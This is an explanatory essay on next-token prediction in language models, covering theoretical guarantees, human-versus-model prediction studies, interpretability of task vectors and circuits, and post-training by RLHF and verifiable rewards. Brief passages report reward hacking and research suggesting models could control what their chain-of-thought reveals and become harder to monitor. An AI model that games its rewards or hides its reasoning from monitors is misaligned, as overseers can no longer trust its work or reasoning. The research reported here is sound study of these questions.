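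The theorem's most important assumption is that the task is natural. If the words people would write next don't separate the categories, τ is large and no improvement in prediction can reduce it. The theorem also assumes that someone finds good weights, which normally takes labelled examples. It applies only to classification, so it gives no guarantee for writing out a translation, and it does not show that training will make ε small. A real network that computes its probabilities from a vector of 768 numbers also cannot match every possible distribution over 50,000 tokens. A second theorem therefore measures ε against the best model with the same output vectors for words, but it covers only tasks that those vectors can express.

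The experiments suggest that at least some ordinary tasks are close to natural. Saunshi and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Using the probabilities of about 30 relevant tokens, they reached 82.6 per cent accuracy, and adding a prompt raised this to 85.4 per cent. Using only one or two words for each category gave 78.7 per cent. The network's final vector gave 87.5 per cent, a result the theory only partly explains, and retraining the whole network for the task gave 91.4 per cent.

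### What later theory adds

A classifier looks at one next-word distribution, but coherence is a property of longer stretches. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, asked whether a model trained one token at a time will also get the next k tokens right together. Their test uses a program that reads the beginning of a real document and then k more tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. They proved that minimising next-token loss in a recurrent network of suitable size gives a model whose output no such program, up to a chosen size and running time, can tell from the real text by more than a small margin ε. (This ε is a different quantity from the one above.)

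The proof shows that any test that can tell the model's text from real text can be used to improve the model's predictions. Suppose a program flags the model's passages more often than real ones, by a margin α. Making the flagged passages slightly less probable then lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token. So if a slightly larger network cannot lower the loss by even ε²/4k, no program of the permitted kind has a margin above ε. The result covers anything that a small enough program can check within k tokens, such as grammar or the steps of a calculation. For example, if a tenth of the calculations in the training text contain mistakes, about a tenth of the model's should too.

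The theorem's conditions are demanding. For a window of k = 100 tokens and a margin of ε = 0.1, ε²/4k is 0.000025 nats per token. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The network's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially.

Cao and Vempala also give an example of text that is much easier to write than to predict. A person can write "The prime factors of 49990139543 are..." by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which computer scientists generally assume is infeasible for large enough numbers. A crime writer has the same advantage, because they chose the murderer before planting the clues.

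Predicting text perfectly can require abilities that its writer lacked. A perfect predictor of the sentence about primes would have to factor numbers that its author could only multiply. In that case, at least, the limit depends on how much computation the model can do rather than on the writer's abilities. Nolfi thinks that the abilities needed to comprehend human text are probably limited to those of the people who wrote it, and that may be true of comprehension. In 2023, Sutskever disputed the view that prediction cannot surpass human performance when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to him.

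Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, shows that a network that predicts text accurately must assign nearby vectors to tokens that tend to occur in similar contexts, and distant vectors to tokens whose contexts differ a lot. But the guarantee has an error term of √(ε/p), where ε is the excess prediction loss and p is the frequency of the rarer token. When ε is 0.0001, the error is 0.1 if the rarer token makes up one per cent of the text. If it appears only once in 10,000 tokens, the error is 1, the largest value that Wang's measure of difference in context can take, so the guarantee doesn't constrain that token's vector. Similar contexts don't guarantee similar meanings either, as "guilty" and "innocent" often appear in the same sentences.

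Wang also shows how prediction can make later training easier. Under simplifying assumptions, a model that predicts accurately puts nearly all its probability on plausible next tokens, so post-training only has to choose among those. One term in the bound on post-training's shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of plausible tokens instead of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 20 plausible tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257, that logarithm falls from 10.8 to 3.0.

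One drawback of learning by prediction is that a good predictor must also capture an author's style, because style affects the words. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, argue that next-token prediction uses part of a network's capacity for wording and style, because the beginning of a document and its continuation have the same author. They call this step of the argument heuristic. They tested it on photographs with five captions each, to separate the effect of the scene from that of each caption's wording. The scene explained 61 per cent of the main part of the representation in a network trained on next-token prediction, and 80 per cent in one trained to give similar vectors to different captions of the same photograph. In a larger experiment on captions and other text from web images, the second method needed 42 times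 fewer training samples to reach the same agreement with an image model.

A caption's wording is noise when the goal is agreement with an image model, but that is a rather special goal. A translator has to preserve the tone of a letter, and a reader who misses an author's sarcasm will misread the author's opinion. The experiment does show that training on prediction does not inherently favor facts over phrasing. Learning either one lowers the loss to the extent that it helps predict the words, and an author's style can affect nearly every sentence.

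### What one judgement is worth

The effect of a rare skill on the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a judgement, such as whether the narrator thinks that Anna acted wrongly. Without the judgement, a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5. With it, the probability rises to 0.95. On that token, the model saves

ln 0.95 − ln 0.5 = 0.64 nats

and, averaged over all the text, it saves 0.00064 nats per token. Even this is a little generous. A model that gives one of two words a probability of 0.95 should be wrong one time in twenty, and if we include the high losses on those occasions, the average saving on such tokens is 0.49 nats. The detective's announcement contributes still less. With eight equally likely suspects, certainty about the murderer saves ln 8, or 2.1 nats, once in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens. That is about 0.00002 nats per token.

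These amounts are tiny compared with the differences in loss between models. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for two open models, with 1.3 billion and 6 billion weights, that imply a gap of about 0.3 nats per token. That is several hundred times the amount by which the judgement lowers the loss, so the larger model could have a much lower loss and still lack the judgement. Such a model is also the worst case in the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues. It could be within 0.00064 nats of the optimum and have all of its excess loss on the one token in 1,000 where the judgement matters.

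Training may still teach rare skills, because the weights change in response to the loss on each token. In ten trillion tokens, ten billion would depend on this judgement, and even a skill that mattered once in a million tokens would come up ten million times. Parts of a rare skill may also be useful elsewhere. Keeping track of who promised what to whom helps a model predict names, pronouns and dialogue, so it may learn most of what it needs to judge Anna from predicting those.

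A network has a limited number of weights, and using some of them for a common pattern may lower the loss more than using them for a rare skill. Simple word cues may also leave a model with much less to gain from learning the skill. If words like "hungry" and "promised" are enough to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.90, a real judgement that raises it to 0.95 saves only another 0.054 nats, about a twelfth of the saving from going straight from 0.5 to 0.95.

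People often need far fewer examples than models do. Sutskever said in a later interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025) that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, a model might need thousands of examples in its training text to learn a skill that people pick up from a handful. Either way, the average loss is too coarse to show whether a model has a particular rare skill, so researchers have to test for it directly.

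### People against small models

In a study by Shlegeris and colleagues, people were worse than a small language model at predicting the next token, although one might expect them to be better if understanding helps prediction. Sixty people played a modern version of Shannon's game, in which they read passages from the web, guessed the next token, and saw the right one after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million weights, did better than every player.

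Practice didn't seem to help. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. But that filter also removed many rare names, which models may know better than people do.

Models train to assign a probability to every possible next token, not just to guess one, so a second experiment estimated the quality of people's probabilities. Because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a passage, 54 participants saw two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one from a small GPT-2 model, and chose one of eleven levels of confidence, from 1 to 99 per cent. People again did worse than small models. This result is less secure than the first, because some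 players found the scoring confusing and people are often poor at expressing confidence as a number.

Yet people were much better than these models at most things one might do with a text. GPT-2 scored far below people on the CoQA reading test, and its writing was less coherent. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to give a suitable probability to every plausible one, including those that depend on an obscure surname or a website's standard phrases. A model can improve its predictions a lot by learning such details without getting any better at following a story.

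The results show that matching human accuracy at prediction is weak evidence that a model has matched human ability at anything else. They also suggest that people can understand a passage without being able to predict much of its wording, since the players presumably followed most of what they read but still guessed wrong about seven times in ten. The results don't refute the argument from the best predictor, because none of these models was close to the best possible one.

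## Do the different tasks use the same machinery inside the model?

The argument from the best predictor doesn't establish how a network computes its probabilities. Given Anna's story, a network might determine once who did what, then use the result to name her, to write the French and to judge whether she was wrong. Or it might run three computations that have little in common. Many researchers who look inside networks started with the narrower question of how a network identifies the task from only a few examples.

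### Inferring the task from examples

Suppose a prompt contains no instruction, only short stories, each followed by "Yes" or "No". The labels might answer a reading question, "Did this person break a promise?", or a moral one, "Did this person act wrongly?" In the first story, Ben promises to return a book but sells it. The label is "Yes", which fits both questions. In the second, Clara promises to attend a lunch but misses it because she stops to help an injured cyclist. The label is "No", which fits only the moral question.

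Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that it amounts to giving each possible task a probability and revising it according to how well that task predicts the examples. The formula is the one that applied to the neighbour's knowledge, with the task as the hidden fact:

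p(answer | prompt) = ∑ p(task | prompt) p(answer | prompt, task)

Suppose reading questions of this sort are four times as common in the training text as moral ones, so the two tasks start at 0.8 and 0.2. All the numbers here are invented.

| Example in the prompt | Probability of the label if the task is reading | Probability of the label if the task is moral | Probability of the moral task afterwards |
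|---|---|---|---|
| Ben sells the book: Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Clara helps the cyclist: No | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Another story like Clara's: No | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.998 |

Ben's story doesn't change the probability of either task, because its label is equally likely under both. For Clara's story, we multiply the reading task's 0.8 by 0.02 to get 0.016, and the moral task's 0.2 by 0.90 to get 0.18. The moral task's share of the total is 0.18/0.196, or 0.92. In a new story, Dev fails to phone his sister as promised because his train is stuck in a tunnel. If "Yes" has probability 0.98 under the reading task and 0.10 under the moral one, its overall probability is 0.80 after Ben's story alone, but adding Clara's reverses the answer by lowering it to 0.17.

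Xie and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary text could teach a model to learn from examples in a prompt because documents tend to keep to one pattern. A short biography often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that recognises the pattern predicts the later sentences better. Prompts full of examples are unlike ordinary documents, since they jump from Einstein's nationality straight to Gandhi's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the method can still work for a model that perfectly predicts a simplified kind of artificial text. The most probable answer becomes the right one as examples accumulate, provided that each example supplies enough evidence about the task to outweigh the odd format. In their experiments on artificial text, larger models learned better from examples than smaller ones, even when their training loss was the same.

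Real models don't predict perfectly, and they may not follow the rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate a condition of Bayesian learning. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner cannot expect the next example to shift its prediction in a known direction, because it should already have made that shift. Even if a model followed the rule exactly, that wouldn't show that anything inside the network represents "the moral question".

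### Vectors that trigger a task

In 2023, two teams found that language models often do represent the task internally. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They ran the model on the examples followed by an irrelevant query, "Plum →", and saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector in the same layer with the saved one. The irrelevant query matters because a vector saved from the original prompt might already contain "Yellow".

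Across 18 simple tasks, including French-to-English translation and naming capitals, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. Without the vector or the examples, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. When the team gave the model examples of putting verbs in the past tense but inserted a vector from a task that used the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

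Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. Each layer has several of these heads, which move information between tokens independently. The team shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they chose the ten heads out of 448 with the largest effect across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

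Adding that vector about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. For Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 68 per cent of the time. Vectors added in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that a vector starts a computation in the layers that follow rather than simply carrying the answer.

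The same ten heads worked for antonyms, capitals and French words, so these tasks share a way of passing on *which* task to do, though the computations that follow may still be quite different. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) found that the function vector for a prompt is close to a sum of vectors from its examples, and that attention gives more weight to the examples that settle which task it is. This fits the Bayesian account rather well, because there too the evidence adds up (in logarithms) and Clara's story counts for more than Ben's.

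However, the vector for a task depends partly on how the task is prompted. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were the same in models with 3 billion weights, and four in models with 8 billion. A model therefore uses partly different heads to reach the same answer when it is told "Map a country to its capital" and when it is shown a list of countries with their capitals.

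A single vector also can't specify every task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an inserted vector acts like one example. In their simplified transformer, one example restricts the model to multiplying its input by a matrix W whose outputs all lie along a single line. A task that translates in both directions requires W to turn x into y and y into x. Both x and y are then outputs of W, so they lie on the same line and y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1, and W can only copy x or reverse its sign.

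Dong and colleagues found the same weakness in a real model, Llama 7B. For English to French, the vector did as well as ten examples, with 84 per cent accuracy against 83. When the prompts mixed English-to-French and French-to-English, the vector reached 35 per cent and the examples 54. For swapping upper and lower case, the vector reached 55 per cent and the examples 100. These tasks are also much simpler than judging Anna, since most of them take in one word and return one word.

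### Information that is present but unused

Researchers often study a network by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from its internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the network may not use it. For example, a neuron might respond whenever a character breaks a promise, yet have no effect on the model's verdict. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes.

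The two methods can give opposite results. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave a Llama model with 3 billion weights five examples of a task, using eight simple tasks in all. A probe of the vector at the last token of the final example identified the task 100 per cent of the time. But replacing that vector with one from another task never made the model switch tasks, in any of the 28 layers. When they set the vector to zero in a middle layer, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because the other examples still carried the information.

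Replacing the vectors at all the example tokens did work for some pairs of tasks. The model switched from repeating a word to capitalising it in 96 per cent of cases. But when only the vectors of the example answers were replaced, the model switched tasks in an average of just 16.7 per cent of cases across all 56 ordered pairs. When the task was to capitalise a word and add a full stop, inserting vectors from plain capitalising never made the model drop the full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the vectors encode a template for the output more than an abstract task. This conclusion may be too strong for larger models and harder tasks, but it is a good reason not to call every such vector a concept.

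In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights. They could identify the task from the model's activations at tokens throughout the prompt, but vectors that could make the model do the task in another prompt formed reliably only at certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. On two counting tasks, vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Tasks with several steps relied on information spread over more tokens.

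Interventions can mislead too. Zeroing a vector had no effect in Cheng and Zhang's study because other parts of the network performed the same function, so a null result doesn't prove that a part is unused. A large artificial change may also put a network into a state that no real text would produce.

### Parts that different tasks share

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that look unrelated. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour of the pencil. For each task, the team swapped activity between prompts to find the circuit, the set of attention heads that produce the answer. Of the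 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 were the same.

Some of the shared heads detect that a word has occurred before ("Robert", "pencil"), and others copy a word from earlier in the text into the answer. The tasks differ mainly in what happens between these steps. In the task with names, a few heads steer the copying away from the repeated name, while in the task with colours, other heads steer it towards the right object. GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the task with names, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. No one could have predicted this rise just from seeing similar patterns of activity in the two tasks.

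Comprehension questions and moral questions about the same story could well share steps like these, since both require the model to find the right person in the text. But tasks need not overlap. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit for comparing the size of numbers, which another team had found in the smaller GPT-2, shares essentially no heads with that model's circuit for the task with names.

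A shared answer format can also make two computations look more alike than they are. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads chosen using a symbolic task also affected answers when the task was put in ordinary language. But both versions ended in "yes" or "no", so the overlap might come partly from producing that kind of answer rather than from weighing the evidence. The same problem would arise in comparing a comprehension question like "Did Anna forget?" with a moral one like "Was Anna wrong?"

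For translation, the most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as smallness or an opening quotation mark in French. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only ten were influential enough to appear in their simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

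The team could change the parts of this computation separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model produce a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be several times stronger than normal to make the model produce synonyms, so they probably capture only part of the mechanism. The shared features also had more direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

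Languages share the most features in the middle layers, while the first and last layers are more specific to each language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, with separate components that turn those features into words. In an informal follow-up at Anthropic, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared English and French versions of paragraphs. The two versions shared more active features in their last sentences than in their first, which suggests that the shared representation becomes fuller as the text goes on.

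So a model may well use many of the same features to read Anna's story whether it is answering a question about it or translating it into French. But these experiments compared one task across several languages, and didn't compare reading with translating. Shared features also don't guarantee a good translation, which also depends on choosing the right words in the other language.

### Parts that specialise

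In people, understanding a sentence and thinking about its subject depend on different parts of the brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence for this from brain scans and stroke patients. A network of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or reason about what someone else is thinking. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations. The paper suggests that models may also need separate mechanisms to use language as people do, and that these could be built in or emerge in training.

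In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a method from brain imaging to look for units that serve particular abilities in 18 models. They identified units that responded much more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, and found that disabling them damaged the models' language more than disabling the same number of other units. The method was less successful for other abilities. Disabling units chosen for reasoning about other minds lowered scores on a test of that ability in some models but not in others.

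*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), gives clearer results. The team tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task had pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. In one social pair, someone either takes the credit for another person's work or helps them with a flat tyre, and the model has to infer anger or gratitude. For every neuron, the team estimated how much swapping its activity between the two prompts would affect the answer. They then selected the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task.

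Two tasks from the same domain shared on average 12.9 per cent of these neurons, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0 per cent. Most of the important neurons therefore differ even between similar tasks. But two random selections of that size would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

Han and colleagues then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with activity from the opposite prompt and tested the model on every other task.

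| Domain of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain, in percentage points | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All 46 tasks used the same text interface and ended in a prediction of the next token, yet damage that impaired one domain largely spared the others. Shared vocabulary might explain some of the grouping, since social tasks mention people and physical ones mention objects. However, GPT-2 represents such words but can't do the reasoning tasks, and it showed only a division between language and everything else. The parallel with the brain is looser than the grouping suggests, because many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, and Han and colleagues assigned them to domains from general knowledge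 of each brain network.

Moral judgement was part of the social domain. Two of that domain's nine tasks were about norms, one on moral judgements and one on socially appropriate behaviour, and others were about beliefs, goals and emotions. When the team grouped all the tasks only by the neurons they shared, the groups came close to the four domains, so judging an act probably uses some of the same neurons as working out what people feel or believe. But the social neurons had the weakest effect of the four sets, and an average over nine tasks may hide a difference between the two about norms and the rest. If the grouping holds for those two, a reading question about how the neighbour felt could share more neurons with a verdict on Anna than with a reading question about whether the cat's bowl would float.

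*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, found features closer to moral content, though it investigated refusals rather than verdicts. Some features respond to particular kinds of harm, such as hidden access points in hacked software, and are active mostly on ordinary text like that used in the first stage of training. They feed into features that respond to harmful requests in general, which are active mostly in conversations with a user and lead to a refusal. When the researchers looked for features using only text from the first stage, they found very few related to refusal. This suggests that a model learns about many separate harms by predicting text, and that later training connects them to a single response.

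## Is a chat or reasoning model still a next-word predictor?

If Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired its general refusal features only in post-training, learning to predict existing text explains only part of what a chat model does. The rest depends on what post-training rewards, which is often something other than prediction.

A chat model still produces its reply in a loop, one token at a time. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) accepts that this loop has the form of a next-token predictor, but argues that the name poorly describes a model that has also learned from the outcomes of its own attempts.

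### From predicting text to earning rewards

Instruction tuning changes the least. Developers collect requests with good replies and train the model to predict the replies. If x is the request and y_1 to y_m are the tokens of the reply, the loss is

L = −(1/m) ∑ log p(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i-1})

Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss, usually counted only on the reply. An instruction-tuned model is therefore still a next-token predictor in every sense, but it predicts what a helpful writer would put. After "Translate to French: The small dog", it predicts "Le petit chien" rather than a sentence about the dog crossing the road.

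Reinforcement learning does without a given reply. The model writes its own, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines it, developers convert human preferences into a reward model and then train the language model to produce replies that people prefer. Raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model, usually a second network, learns to give each reply y a score R(y) such that

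p(a rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 0.85 means that about 70 raters in 100 prefer a. The language model then trains to maximise

J = average of R(y) − β × KL(p, p_ref)

where the average runs over replies that the model itself writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from p_ref, the ones it had before this stage. The constant β sets the penalty for moving.

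Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which researchers usually call verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give its objective as

J = average of r

where r is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Some developers add the KL penalty here too.

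The best possible model is different under each objective. In the earlier example, "cat" followed a context three times in four and "squirrel" one time in four, and the cross-entropy loss was lowest when the model matched those frequencies. If a program instead gives a reward of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "squirrel", the average reward equals the probability the model gives "cat", so the best model gives "cat" a probability of 1, regardless of how often people write "squirrel".

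A single update has changed much less. McGoldrick compares the two training loops, and both make certain tokens more probable given the tokens before them. Pretraining does this for the tokens that came next in a document, while reinforcement learning does it for the tokens in attempts that scored well. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, for an average reward of 0.25. In a simple scheme, each success counts as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below, and training raises or lowers the log-probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that difference.

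McGoldrick illustrates the difference with two chess programs. One trains on a database of grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other is an ideal engine that has explored every possible game and plays the move most likely to win. Suppose nine in ten grandmasters would fall into a certain trap. The first program should give the losing move a probability of 0.9, because that accurately predicts what grandmasters would do. The second would avoid that move however popular it was. Both programs output one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

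A reasoning model is partly a next-word predictor and partly a system trained to succeed at tasks. It starts as a model that imitates text, can learn only from attempts that the imitator was likely enough to make, and keeps some of the imitator's habits. Developers also have to decide what counts as success for text, whereas the rules of chess determine who won.

### How trainers grade the three tasks

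Pretraining grades all three tasks about Anna in the same way, by how well the model predicts the next token, whereas reinforcement learning needs a separate grader for each task.

Reading is the easiest to grade, at least when the answer is short. A program can check whether the reply to "Who forgot to feed the cat?" is "Anna", allowing for variants like "It was Anna". A question about why the neighbour was upset has many good answers, and a simple rule can't recognise them all. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes this failure of rule-based rewards to extend to complex tasks as a key limitation.

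For translation, a trainer can compare the output with a human reference, but the comparison is crude. Suppose the reference is "Anna avait promis de nourrir le chat du voisin" ("Anna had promised to feed the neighbour's cat"), and the reward is the share of a translation's words that appear in it. "Anna avait refusé de nourrir le chat du voisin" scores 8 out of 9, although it means that she refused. "Anna s'était engagée à donner à manger au chat du voisin" is a good translation but scores only 4 out of 11. BLEU would also rank the wrong translation higher. A network trained on human ratings of translations can give a more accurate score, but it can also be wrong. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* warns that both hand-written rewards and reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good.

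No reference answer exists for the verdict on Anna, so raters' preferences have to do. Suppose 70 raters in 100 prefer "No, she just forgot" to "Yes, she broke a promise". The reward model then gives the lenient reply a lead of 0.85. If these are the only two replies, and the model previously gave them equal probability, the RLHF objective is highest when the lenient one has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85/β))

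This is 0.70 with β = 1, the same as the raters' split, and 0.9998 with β = 0.1. A divided group of raters can therefore produce a model that gives the same verdict almost every time, without anyone having established whether Anna was wrong. A group with the opposite majority would have produced the opposite verdict in the same way.

Developers can also write down principles and have people, or another model, grade replies against them. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI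 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

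A grader who applied these values to a conversation with Anna could mark down a reply that flattered her or ignored the hungry cat. The grader would still need a view on whether forgetting was wrong, because the values mainly concern how the model should treat people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases. According to one passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model may consider what a user would think on reflection, for example that they would regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has made.

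A written standard at least lets people measure how well a model meets it. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Constantin reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. Whether such training affects what models do, as well as what they write about right and wrong, is a separate question.

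### What reasoning text adds

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. The steps are ordinary tokens from the same loop, but the final prediction can now depend on them.

Writing reasoning steps before an answer lets a model do more computation. If a network with 60 layers answers immediately, the first token of its answer can depend on at most 60 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes 200 tokens first, each one depends on the pass before it, so the answer can depend on about 12,000 layers in sequence. The steps also store intermediate results that later passes can use through attention. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write 340, then 68, then their sum, and each of these is easier to get right than giving 408 immediately.

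The probability of an answer is then a weighted sum over the possible workings, like the earlier sum over what the neighbour knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "408" has probability 0.3 with no working, 0.98 after correct working and 0.01 after faulty working. A model whose working is correct nine times in ten reaches 408 about 88 per cent of the time. If its working were correct only one time in four, it would reach 408 about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if it answered at once.

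When a model is rewarded for answers that can be checked, nobody has to supply the correct reasoning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that the model can explore different routes, and training reinforces those that end in a correct answer, whereas fine-tuning on worked solutions ties it to one given route. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on long worked reasoning and then use reinforcement learning, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026).

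Moral questions have no answer key, so this training can help a model answer them only if the skill carries over from other subjects. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites one study in which reinforcement learning on mathematics generalised to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning did, and another that found such generalisation uneven.

Better prediction can partly replace written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing anything down when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy loss in bits. The loss of 3.4 bits per token for "The dog chased the cat" gives a perplexity of 10.6, as if the model were choosing among 10.6 equally likely tokens each time. Some changes to the network's architecture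 also improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the model's ability to control what its written reasoning shows.

Wang and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability. The post also mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its vectors through the same layers repeatedly and so does more computation before each token.

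### Creating abilities or drawing them out

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods in modern AI are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. On this view, post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do.

In the best-known experiment on that side, Yue and colleagues gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The invented figures below show how training can improve the first attempt and still reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

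| | Success per attempt, base model | Success per attempt, after training | Solved within 256 attempts, base model | Solved within 256 attempts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Average | 3.5% | 30% | 99.7% | 50% |

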